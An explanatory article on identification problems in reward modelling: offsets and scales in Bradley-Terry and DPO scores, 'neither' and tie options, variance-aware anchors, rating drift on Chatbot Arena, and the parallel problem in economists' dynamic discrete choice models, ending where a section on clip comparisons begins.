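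Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on the same cancellation to avoid training a separate reward model. Rawat sets out the derivation. First solve the formula for the best policy to get the score, then subtract the scores of two responses:

r(x, y) = τ log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + τ log Z(x)

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = τ log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − τ log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]

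The term τ log Z(x) is an offset, so it drops out of the second line. This makes the method practical, because nobody could sum over every possible response to compute Z(x). The developer puts the second line into the training loss and adjusts the language model's own probabilities to fit the raters' choices.

We can also compute scores from a policy trained this way by dropping τ log Z(x) from the first line. Rawat does this with τ = 0.5 in a small example where an engine's mileage serves as the prompt and the decision to keep or replace the engine as the response.

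| Mileage | Decision | Original reward | Reward read off the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.5 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.5 | −0.40 |

The gap between keeping and replacing is 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage in both columns. But keeping a low-mileage engine has a higher original reward than keeping a high-mileage one, and the recovered rewards reverse that order.

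### Uses in which the offset matters

The offset does matter when a developer accepts only responses that score above a fixed threshold. If the threshold is zero, a developer using the scores in the table of A, B, G and H accepts no responses without the offset, but accepts both replies to the first prompt with it. The offset also matters when a developer selects the best 30% of responses from many prompts as training data. A developer can safely compare the average scores of two language models only if both answer the same prompts.

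Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variance in reward models' scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. They tested six models with seven to eight billion parameters, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, the estimated between-prompt share was 34% to 64% for the models and about zero for human ratings of the same responses. On an earlier set, HelpSteer, it was 45% to 65% for eighteen scoring models and 26% for the human ratings. Training on comparisons can't fully explain this pattern, because the models trained on ratings also showed it, even though their training loss penalises wrong offsets.

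These offsets still carried useful information. The researchers pooled four HelpSteer responses to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30% that each reward model scored highest. Raters had graded helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the selected responses averaged 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for the whole pool. The researchers then subtracted from each model score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This preserved the rankings within prompts but lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, including by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three trained on comparisons. Their loss function did not train those three to recognize which prompts had better responses, but they had learned something about it, presumably because features that predict quality within a prompt also predict it between prompts.

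A developer can't count on this to keep a threshold meaningful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds for six reward models that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. For five of the models, the same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the responses in the other half, but 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. The two datasets contain responses from different sources, so part of the increase may reflect real differences in quality.

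Ratings can supply the missing information during training. In a further experiment, the researchers trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings in three ways. One version had to match each prompt's average rating, one had to match averages shuffled between prompts, and one learned only from differences within prompts. They tested the models on 1,123 new prompts. At the larger of two sizes, the version with correct averages selected responses that raters had scored 0.12 points higher than those chosen by the version without averages. The version without averages was slightly more accurate at ranking responses within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), so a benchmark that only compares responses to the same prompt would give the higher score to the model that is worse at selecting training data. It is still unproven that better selection improves a language model trained on the selected data.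 A preliminary comparison of raw scores with scores that had their offsets removed found no difference.

Comparisons can reveal and correct errors that depend on who wrote a response. If a reward model adds a bonus to everything a particular chatbot writes, the bonus doesn't cancel when raters compare that chatbot with another. *CHARM* (2025) recalibrates reward models using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. Training on the recalibrated data raised results on one benchmark by 0.74 points on average, while training on uncalibrated data hardly helped.

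### The scale of the scores

As in any logit, the assumed spread of the noise sets the scale of the scores. The best policy depends on the scores only through r / τ, so multiplying r and τ by the same number leaves it unchanged. But developers who reuse the same τ with a different reward model can get a different policy. Suppose the original language model gives only replies A and B, equally often. If B scores 0.2 higher than A and τ = 0.1, the trained model gives B 88% of the time. If the comparisons come from hurried raters with twice the noise, the gap in scores halves and B's share falls to 73%. Halving τ as well brings B's share back to 88%.

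A developer can avoid this by capping the KL divergence at a fixed budget instead of penalising it, since multiplying all the scores by a positive number then doesn't change which policy scores highest. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of the budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. With a budget much larger than that logarithm, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. The formula fitted their experiments well, but these used a large reward model in place of human raters.

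Neither approach corrects for noise that differs between prompts. Suppose raters judge recipes reliably but often miss errors in medical answers. The same true difference in quality between two answers then produces a smaller difference in scores for medical prompts, and the language model learns less from it. This change in scale affects the policy, unlike a constant added to all of a prompt's scores, which cancels out.

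The assumed shape of the noise matters for the same reason. Logistic and Cauchy noise can fit the same choices with very different gaps between rewards. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, which is true when it is used to pick the best of several. When it is used to train a policy with a KL penalty, the sizes of the gaps matter too, so the two noise assumptions lead to different policies.

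Measurements confirm that scores lack a common unit. *InfAlign* (2024) took a reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness and scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts. In the paper's sense, a calibrated model gives each response a score that matches its rank among the 100. For most prompts the scores didn't match the ranks, and the size of the mismatch varied from prompt to prompt, so the same score can mean different things for different prompts. This isn't a failure of training, because the Bradley-Terry loss isn't designed to produce this kind of calibration. *RewardVerse* (2026) compared six reward models for video after converting their scores to a scale from 1 to 5. Two gave mostly low scores and two gave many scores near the top, so a 4 from one model is not equivalent to a 4 from another.

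The table summarises which uses depend on each convention.

| Use of the scores | Does a prompt's offset matter? | Does the overall scale matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best response to one prompt | No | No |
| Training a policy with a KL penalty | No | Yes, relative to τ |
| Training a policy with a KL budget | No | No |
| Selecting the best responses across prompts | Yes | No |
| Accepting responses above a fixed threshold | Yes | Yes, unless the threshold is zero |
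| Adding the scores of two reward models for one prompt | No | Yes, if the two scales change by different factors |

### Adding helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers often want responses that are both helpful and harmless. One approach is to collect separate comparisons for each quality, train a reward model on each set and add the two scores. The sum then depends on the scale of each score, which is fixed by the noise in that model's comparisons.

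In an invented example, a helpfulness model subtracts 1.0 for each factual error and a harmlessness model subtracts 1.5 for each dangerous instruction. Adding their scores makes one dangerous instruction as bad as 1.5 factual errors. No rater made that judgment, because one group compared replies only for helpfulness and the other only for harmlessness. The ratio would change if the harmlessness raters worked more or less carefully, even if nobody's values changed.

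| Noise of the harmlessness raters | Weight per dangerous instruction | Errors as bad as one dangerous instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Half the standard | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Twice the standard | −0.75 | 0.75 |

Suppose the choice is between a safe reply with one error and an accurate reply with one dangerous instruction. The safe reply scores −1.0 in every row. The dangerous reply scores −3.0, −1.5 and −0.75, so it wins only in the last row, where careless harmlessness raters have made the language model less cautious.

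Rescaling both sets of scores to the same variance only replaces one unstated exchange rate with another, which depends on the replies used to measure the variance. If few of those replies are dangerous, the harmlessness scores vary little, and rescaling magnifies each remaining difference.

A developer who wants to measure the exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness has to ask raters which reply is better overall when one is more helpful and the other less harmful. Fitting a logit to these answers, with the two scores as attributes, gives a weight for each score, and the ratio of the weights is the exchange rate. The pairs need different mixes of errors and dangers to meet the rank condition. The developer can instead choose the exchange rate openly as a policy.

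Offsets don't affect which reply to a prompt has the highest summed score, but they can matter when scores are combined in other ways. If a developer takes the lower of the two scores, to penalise a reply that fails on either count, raising all the harmlessness scores for a prompt by the same amount can change which reply wins. It can also change which replies are rejected for falling below a harmlessness threshold.

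### Reward models in 2026

Comparison-trained reward models are still standard in research. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the Bradley-Terry loss the default for reward modelling with pairwise data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested sixteen reward models, of which ten were trained only on comparisons and two on both comparisons and ratings. The sample is not representative, because seven of the ten belong to one family. It also provides little evidence about how much the developers of leading commercial chatbots rely on human comparisons.

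Reward now also comes from sources other than human raters. Liu and colleagues describe two, feedback from AI systems and rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. A verified reward has no free offset, because a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0 for every prompt. Its level and scale are still conventions, but the developer sets them explicitly.

The limits remain when a language model replaces human raters. If the model compares pairs of responses, the loss is the same and still leaves the offsets free. Rawat adds that the preferences no longer trace back to a sample of people. A language model can instead rate each response on its own, which gives every score a level. But when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two commercial models rate HelpSteer2 responses this way, 46% and 50% of the variance in the ratings lay between prompts, compared with almost none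 for human raters.

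## Letting raters reject every response: thresholds in reward modelling

Comparisons between replies to the same prompt don't determine that prompt's offset, so the scores can't show whether the best reply is any good. This matters in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If all N are bad, the user still gets one of them. A developer can try to estimate the missing zero point by letting raters reject both replies, or by asking them whether each reply passes a fixed threshold.

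### Training on rejections

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add a "neither" option to the usual comparison and train the reward model as a logit with three alternatives. The score R(x, y) is the reply's utility minus the utility of rejection, so rejection itself always scores zero. For two replies the loss is

−R(x, chosen) + log [1 + exp(R(x, y₁)) + exp(R(x, y₂))]

where R(x, chosen) is zero if the rater rejects both. As in any logit with a no-choice option, the score is the log-odds of choosing the reply over rejection. Rho and Lee call a reply acceptable if its score is positive.

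The 1 inside the logarithm fixes the offset of the scores. In the earlier example, replies A and B score 0.5 and 0.7 relative to rejection, 21% of raters reject both, and the average loss is 1.06. Adding 3 to both scores would leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, but it raises this average to 1.48 because the loss on each rejection rises from 1.54 to 4.31.

### The film-review test

Rho and Lee tested the method on a small language model that continues film reviews. They scored each continuation with a separate sentiment classifier, rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, and counted a continuation as acceptable if its score was positive. To simulate raters, they generated two continuations for each of 12,000 review openings, added Gumbel noise to the continuations' sentiment scores and to a score of zero for rejection, and recorded the option with the highest resulting score as the choice.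 They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

The noise was large compared with the scores, so a simulated rater rejected both continuations 16% of the time when both were perfectly positive, and accepted one 42% of the time when both were completely negative.

As N rose from 1 to 32, the average sentiment of the selected replies improved, but the number of unacceptable replies that the reward model scored above zero rose from 104 to 210. Choosing the highest-scoring reply itself produces such errors. Suppose every reply to a hard prompt is bad, and the reward model mistakenly gives 5% of them a positive score. The highest-scoring of 32 replies will then have a positive score 81% of the time, because one mistake among the 32 is enough.

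Rho and Lee's remedy is to raise the threshold as N grows. They collect the reward model's scores for replies to hard prompts and let F(t) be the share of scores at or below t. They then choose the threshold τ so that

F(τ)ᴺ = F(0)

which means that the best of N replies passes τ as rarely as a single reply passes zero. In the example with 5% mistakes, the threshold for 32 replies is a score that only 0.16% of replies exceed.

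In the film test, the system wrote 16 replies and stopped if the best scored above 0.599. Otherwise it wrote 16 more and required a score above 0.748. If no reply passed, it could decline to answer.

| Method | Unacceptable replies passed | Acceptable replies failed | Share of passed replies that were acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold of zero | 210 | 74 | 88.0% |
| Two batches of 16, threshold of zero | 225 | 73 | 87.0% |
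| Two batches of 16, raised thresholds | 63 | 548 | 94.3% |

The raised thresholds cut false acceptances by 70%, but the share of acceptable replies that passed fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. Working in batches cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds but did not reduce errors, since the version with a threshold of zero made slightly more than best-of-32. The paper reports using 1,000 prompts, but its counts for each method add up to 2,000, so the percentages are safer to rely on than the counts.

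### Is the reward fully identified?

Rho and Lee describe their reward as "fully identified". Choices do identify R under their assumptions, but a developer should check three of these before relying on R's zero point.

The model fixes the scale by giving the errors the standard Gumbel spread. Noisier raters would shrink all the scores towards zero without changing their signs, so a threshold of zero would still give the same verdicts. The raised thresholds would too, if the developer recalculated them from the new scores. But the shrinkage would affect uses that depend on the scale, such as training with a fixed KL penalty.

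The zero also relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Rho and Lee call IIA a tolerable approximation but say correlated alternatives would need a richer model. Two replies by the same language model to the same prompt may well be correlated. In the earlier nested logit, A's log-odds against rejection were 0.5 with B also on offer and 0.9 with A alone. An ordinary logit trained on pairs would therefore underestimate A's chance of acceptance when the system must decide whether to show A alone.

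The third assumption is about what the zero means. Rho and Lee let the rejection threshold vary by prompt, since people may tolerate small mistakes in a poem but not in a factual answer. A score therefore measures how far a reply exceeds the standard for its prompt. The next table shows the four replies from the previous section, with quality as the weighted sum of errors and length. The second prompt has a stricter threshold.

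| Reply | Prompt | Quality | Threshold | Score against rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | −2.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | First | −1.8 | −2.5 | 0.7 |
| G | Second | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| H | Second | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

G has the highest quality of the four, but most raters would reject it. A developer deciding which replies to show users needs the last column. A developer who uses it to pick the best-written replies as training data will favour replies to prompts on which raters are easily satisfied. The "neither" answers replace an arbitrary offset with a meaningful one, but they can't be used to separate the quality of a prompt's replies from the strictness of its threshold.

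The film test did not examine any of this. The simulated raters followed the same logit that the researchers then fitted, with the right scale, independent errors and a threshold of zero for every prompt. The test shows that a small network can learn the scores when the model is true, but it provides no evidence that people reject replies in this way.

### Discarding the "neither" answers

Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing the data when raters reject many replies. Deleting a random half of the "neither" answers raises every score by log 2, or 0.69, so a reply that should score −0.5 scores 0.19 and is wrongly counted as acceptable. Deleting all of them leaves the scores with no zero point to separate acceptable replies from unacceptable ones.

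Some developers have collected such answers and then excluded them from their data. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to compare each pair of replies. Raters could say that one reply was slightly better, better or much better, or that neither was valid. The guidelines reserved the last answer for egregious failures, such as two wrong answers about the time in Singapore. Even if the researchers had kept these judgements, zero on the reward scale would have separated egregious failures from all other replies, which is a much lower standard than "good enough".

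In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) dropped every comparison that any rater answered with "neither". This rule removes more pairs as the number of raters per pair grows. If each rater independently rejects a pair with probability 5%, it removes 14% of pairs judged by three people and 23% of those judged by five. It also removes the worst pairs most often, so the reward model has fewer examples of bad replies to learn from.

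If IIA holds, deleting individual "neither" answers does not distort the ranking, because the remaining raters split between A and B in the same proportions as in a forced choice. The developer loses only the zero point of the reward scale and some precision.

If IIA fails, the ranking itself can change. Suppose 550 of 1,000 raters prefer B and 450 prefer A, but those who prefer B are experts with higher standards.

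| | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 450 | 550 |
| Reject both replies | 45 | 165 |
| Remain after deletion | 405 | 385 |

After the deletion A wins, because the experts lose more of their votes. A dual-response format would keep those votes.

Votes on Chatbot Arena provide a rough test of how much this matters in practice. Voters compare replies from two anonymous models and say that one is better, that they are tied or that both are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions did not change. In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. Under IIA, a rising threshold would leave that share unchanged, so deleting rejections seems to have done little damage to the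 ranking of models. However, the result is an average over many prompts, so opposite errors on different prompts could cancel out.

### Ties are a different answer

A rater who declares a tie means that the two replies are about equally good, whether both are excellent or both are useless. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a model of ties that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967. A tie occurs when the difference in utility, errors included, is smaller than a threshold η. With logistic noise,

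P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B) − η]))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(B) − V(A) − η]))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Setting η to zero gives the Bradley-Terry model. The table compares ties in this model, for η = 0.5, with rejections in a separate question that offers "neither" instead of a tie.

| Scores of the two replies against rejection | Tie | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 24% | 21% |
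| −2.5 and −2.3 | 24% | 85% |
| 3.0 and −1.0 | 2% | 5% |

Ties depend only on the difference between the two scores, so lowering both by 3 doesn't affect them, and they can't be used to identify a prompt's offset. They can't fix the scale either, since choices determine η only relative to the spread of the noise. A button labelled "tie or both bad" would mix judgements that the responses are about equally good with judgements that both are bad.

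Votes on Arena fit this account of ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across model pairs with plenty of votes, and 21.1% across pairs that are nearly equal in strength. Chen and colleagues found that ties did not change as "both are bad" votes rose.

How to handle ties depends on the model. In Rao and Kupper's model, deleting ties exaggerates the gap between replies. For A and B with η = 0.5, B wins 42.6% of comparisons and A wins 33.2%, so deleting the ties gives a gap of 0.25 instead of 0.20. Counting each tie as half a win for each side, as Chatbot Arena once did, gives 0.19. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) also describes Davidson's 1970 model, which has the same odds of A winning rather than B as the Bradley-Terry model. Deleting ties is therefore harmless in Davidson's model, for the same reason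 that deleting rejections is harmless under IIA.

The HelpSteer2-Preference raters had no tie option, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences. But when a pair's judgements averaged to zero, as they did for 22% of the sample, the researchers left the pair out of training. Such pairs are evidence of small gaps between responses, and a reward model trained without them will tend to overstate those gaps. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) trains on ties instead, though it leaves human-labelled data with ties to future work.

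### Two thresholds and a learned variance

Raters may agree about one reply and disagree about another. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that represent this by giving each reply a mean utility r and a standard deviation s. Utilities are normally distributed, and the probability that a rater prefers the first reply to the second is

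Φ([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / √[s(y₁)² + s(y₂)²])

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. As in the earlier probit, comparisons leave the level and scale of utility free. In the Bradley-Terry model, the fixed spread of the noise sets one scale for all prompts. Here, if raters compare only replies to the same prompt, every prompt has its own free scale as well as its own free level. And with only two replies to a prompt, their comparison supplies one probability for four unknowns.

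Fang and colleagues add anchors, which are judgements of a single reply against a fixed threshold. A reply passes the threshold τ with probability Φ([r − τ] / s). Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and a reply passes them with probabilities of 0.841 and 0.5. We can recover its mean and standard deviation in three steps:

1. Convert the probabilities with the inverse of Φ. Since Φ(1) = 0.841 and Φ(0) = 0.5, the thresholds lie one standard deviation below the mean and exactly at the mean.
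2. The thresholds are 2 apart and also one standard deviation apart, so s = 2.
3. The mean is one standard deviation above the lower threshold, so r = 0 + 1 × 2 = 2.

With only the lower threshold, the first step would establish that r / s = 1 and nothing more.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Passes 0 | Passes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 84.1% | 69.1% |

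Comparisons between replies would not show which row is right, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number does not change the comparisons or the pass rates at a threshold of zero. A single "neither" option has the same limitation, so Rho and Lee have to assume a scale.

The positions of the two thresholds are a convention. Placing them at 0 and 1 would halve both the mean and the standard deviation. The thresholds still help because they put all replies on the same scale, as long as they mean the same thing for every prompt and every rater.

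If some raters are stricter than others, the model counts their disagreement about standards as uncertainty about the reply. Suppose a reply's utility has a standard deviation of 1, and each rater's thresholds shift together, with a standard deviation of 1 across raters. The pass rates then imply that the utility has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Comparisons can reveal this error because a rater's strictness cancels when she compares two replies. For two replies with mean utilities of 2 and 1, the pass rates imply that 69% of raters will choose the better one, but 76% do. To measure strictness directly, the developer needs several raters to judge the same reply and each rater to judge several replies.

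### Results with anchors from other models

In simulations with known means and standard deviations, Fang and colleagues' two-anchor model recovered both, while models trained only on comparisons did not. They then trained reward models on four datasets of divided preferences. The threshold judgments in these datasets came from model scores rather than from people. Fang and colleagues scored every reply with Skywork, an existing reward model, or with one of two DeepSeek language models, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores.

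The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks for models with three billion parameters. The anchors in the last row come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Reward model | MultiPref data: RewardBench | MultiPref data: PPE-P | HelpSteer3 data: RewardBench | HelpSteer3 data: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Learned variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
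| Learned variance, two anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Learning the variance without anchors helped little or not at all. Anchors helped a great deal on RewardBench but less on PPE-P, where the plain Bradley-Terry model did best among the models trained on MultiPref. Fang and colleagues report that most of the RewardBench gain remained with half the anchor data.

Better identification is only one possible reason for these gains. Unlike the other models in the table, the anchored models also learned from a strong outside judge, and this could improve a reward model even if the variance were already identified.

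The labels also change what the standard deviation means. In the theory, each label is a fresh draw from raters' varying opinions, but in the experiments, each judge scored each reply only once. A network that could predict that score perfectly would give pass probabilities of zero or one, and the estimated standard deviation would shrink towards zero, however much people disagreed. The anchors therefore provide information partly about how hard the judge's score is to predict. The training objective combines this with the comparisons, which still carry information about human disagreement.

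The learned variance did help with best-of-N selection. Fang and colleagues ranked replies by r + Φ⁻¹(q) × s, where r is the mean reward and s its standard deviation, so a q below 0.5 penalises uncertain replies. With q = 0.25, a reply with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 gets 0.65, and ranks below one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gets 1.16. The selected replies scored higher on another reward model when q was lower. The anchored models also did better than the others in best-of-N selection and remained stable when the researchers trained a language model against them, while the unanchored variance model soon deteriorated.

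This ranking doesn't depend on the level or the common scale, since changing either changes all the values for a prompt in the same way. If the anchors improved the ranking, it must have been by helping the network separate r from s, which two replies per prompt can't do alone.

### Human ratings and moving thresholds

Human ratings could supply anchors without another model. A five-point rating has four boundaries, and each works as a threshold. Two are enough to set the level and scale, and the other two can be used to test whether the normal distribution fits. HelpSteer2 contains five-point ratings from several people for each reply.

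Such ratings are reasonably consistent after cleaning. Wang and colleagues measure agreement in HelpSteer2 with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. It was 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. For comparisons it was 0.489 in the raw data, 0.843 after they removed outlying judgements and pairs with wide disagreement, and 0.878 after they also removed pairs that averaged zero. Much of the apparent advantage of comparisons therefore comes from removing difficult cases. These figures also don't measure whether raters agree on which rating is good enough, and raters could disagree about that even if they agreed on ratings and preferences.

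Individual raters can be inconsistent too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people rated prompts on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave 100 to a request to override boron control systems and 0 to a reworded version. The standard deviation of the differences between paired ratings was about 15 points, although some of that spread reflects real differences between the prompts.

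Ratings are also coarse. When two replies in HelpSteer2 had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. The problem is worse when a language model is the judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) finds that GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values on a scale from 0 to 100 and gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs. When asked directly which reply in a tied pair was better, it almost always chose one, and was right 78.5% of the time. A developer may therefore want to use comparisons to find the best reply and a threshold to decide whether to use it.

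Combining the two kinds of data can also improve the ranking. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues' plain Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5% and a model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. Training the second model further on comparisons, weighted by the strength of each preference, raised its score to 93.7%. RewardBench compares replies to the same prompt, so it can't test whether this further training preserved the zero point set by the ratings.

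Even a well-measured threshold can change over time. Over Chen and colleagues' whole period, May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If we count ties as acceptances, this corresponds in the logit model to a rise of 0.50 in the utility of rejection, equal to half a factual error in the running example. A reply that scored 0.3 in 2023 would score −0.2 in 2024.

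A change in who votes can't fully explain the rise, because it also appears within the same voter, at 1.90 points a month. However, voters are identified by network address, which several people may share. Newcomers who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. The rise persisted when the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. They suggest that people's standards rose as AI improved, but note that voters may instead have become better at spotting flaws, which would have the same effect on the votes.

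Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by estimating a monthly adjustment for each model from pairs that did not include it. This cut the average trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer who collects rejections over a long period can do something similar by including the same set of earlier reply pairs in every batch and estimating a separate constant for "neither" each time.

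## Choices in sequences, where a zero payoff for doing nothing is a real assumption

When a rater answers a single question, setting the utility of "neither" to zero only fixes the level of utility. But when today's choice affects later ones, setting it to zero can change an analyst's predictions. For example, a café owner who closes down this year gives up next year's profit and will have to pay to reopen.

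Economists study such decisions with dynamic discrete choice models, which add the future to the utility of each action:

value of an action = payoff now + error term + δ × expected value of the next state

The state is whatever matters for later choices, such as whether the café is open. Its value is the payoff the owner can expect from then on if she chooses well every year. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff next year counts compared with the same payoff now.

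### Two sets of payoffs for the same behaviour

Suppose opening a closed café costs 3, and the café earns nothing until the following year. An open café makes a profit of 1 a year, and an owner who closes it sells the equipment for 2. The discount factor is 0.9 and the errors are standard Gumbel.

In the solved model, an open café is worth 3.484 more than a closed one. The log-odds of opening a closed café are therefore −3 + 0.9 × 3.484 = 0.14, and the log-odds of keeping an open café open are 1 − 2 + 0.9 × 3.484 = 2.14. Owners open closed cafés 53% of the time and keep open cafés open 89% of the time.

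An analyst who sees only these choices might assume that being closed always has a payoff of zero. She would then estimate the payoffs in the last column, which predict exactly the same choices.

| Action | True payoff | Payoff if being closed is set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 0 | 0 |
| Open | −3 | −1.2 |
| Stay open | 1 | 0.8 |
| Close down | 2 | 0 |

The two columns differ by a transformation called potential shaping, which computer scientists have known since the 1990s. It gives each state s a number h(s), called its potential, and changes the payoffs as follows:

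new payoff = old payoff + δ × h(next state) − h(current state)

Here h is 2 for an open café and 0 for a closed one, so the payoff of opening becomes −3 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = −1.2. Over several years, the amount added for each next state cancels the amount subtracted when the owner gets there. Only −h(first state) remains, and it is the same for every plan from that state, so her choices don't change.

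### What the analyst has to supply

John Rust showed in 1994 that choices do not identify the payoffs in dynamic discrete choice models. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that the analyst must supply the discount factor, the error distribution, and the current and future payoffs of one reference action in every state. The choice probabilities then determine all the other payoffs. If the analyst supplies different values, there are always other payoffs that fit the same data.

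The café has four payoffs, but owners' choices provide only two probabilities, one for each state, so the analyst sets two of the payoffs to zero. Doing this for staying closed is harmless here, because adding the same amount to every payoff in every year doesn't affect anyone's choice, but doing it for closing down assumes that used equipment is worthless.

Setting both to zero gives −1.2, which is the cost of opening a café and closing it a year later (−3 + 0.9 × 2), compared with staying closed throughout. It is not the cost of opening alone. Magnac and Thesmar prove that choices identify this kind of comparison once the discount factor and error distribution are known.

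The discount factor matters just as much. An analyst who assumes that owners ignore the future can fit the same data by setting the payoff of opening to 0.14 and that of staying open to 2.14, both relative to being closed. She would conclude that owners prefer paying for equipment and opening to being closed, even without any future profit.

Even when analysts assume a known final date, they must still supply the reference payoffs. Magnac and Thesmar show that the discount factor can be identified if some variable affects what owners expect later but not the current comparison described above. However, Abbring and Daljord (2020) find that such exclusion restrictions do not, in general, identify a single discount factor.

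### Which predictions survive

An analyst may not need the true payoffs if every set of payoffs that fits the data gives the same prediction. The table compares predictions from the true payoffs with predictions from the version that assigns a payoff of zero to being closed.

| Change | Open a closed café: true payoffs | Open a closed café: zero version | Keep a café open: true payoffs | Keep a café open: zero version |
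|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 53% | 89% | 89% |
| Grant of 1 for opening | 61% | 61% | 81% | 81% |
| Cost of opening halved | 65% | 58% | 75% | 85% |
| Floods destroy a fifth of cafés each year | 32% | 44% | 78% | 85% |

The true payoffs and the zero version predict the same response to the grant, because it adds a known amount to the payoff of opening. Halving the cost also acts like a grant, but its size depends on the estimated cost, so it is worth 1.5 under the true payoffs and 0.6 in the zero version.

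By the next year, the floods close a fifth of the cafés that owners choose to open or keep open, leaving nothing to sell. The zero version underestimates the damage because its payoff of −1.2 for opening already includes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from selling the equipment later, which is possible only 80% of the time after the floods begin. The predictions in the last two rows fail Gao's test because equivalent payoffs give different answers.

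Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, derive the general conditions. For changes to payoffs alone, behaviour is identified whatever the transitions between states if the analyst:

- adds amounts that she can specify before estimating the model
- multiplies all payoffs by the same number
- adds the same amount to all payoffs.

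Predictions also still hold if she removes an option without changing the transitions between states under the remaining options. For other changes to payoffs, such as replacing one group's payoffs with another's, predictions hold only under special conditions on the transitions. The effects of changing the transitions are identified only under restrictive conditions.

Some of these predictions can still be correct if the analyst makes a correct assumption about the form of the payoffs. Suppose profit depends in a known way on market demand, which owners can't influence. The analyst can then predict how owners would respond to more volatile demand, even if she doesn't know the value of their equipment.

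The analyst can identify how a known grant changes owners' expected payoffs. For some other changes, the analyst can predict behaviour but not how much people gain.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also show that the problem matters in practice, using an earlier study of whether American farmers plant crops. That study set some of the costs of switching land use to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used farmland resale prices to measure the value of each state in the model and rejected those zeros, though their test relies on further assumptions about the land market. The original and corrected models predicted the same long-run response to crop returns. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to a higher replanting cost, which resembles a fertiliser tax.

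Without such data, an analyst can report a range. If she knows only that used equipment sells for between 0 and 2, she can predict that halving the cost of opening would raise the opening rate to between 58% and 65%. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, gives a general method for computing such ranges. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) cites a 2026 article by the same four economists on counterfactual analysis in these models.

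### Raters who compare stretches of behaviour

Developers can also learn rewards for sequences by showing raters two clips, such as clips of a robot at work, and asking which is better. They usually fit a Bradley-Terry model in which each clip's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps.

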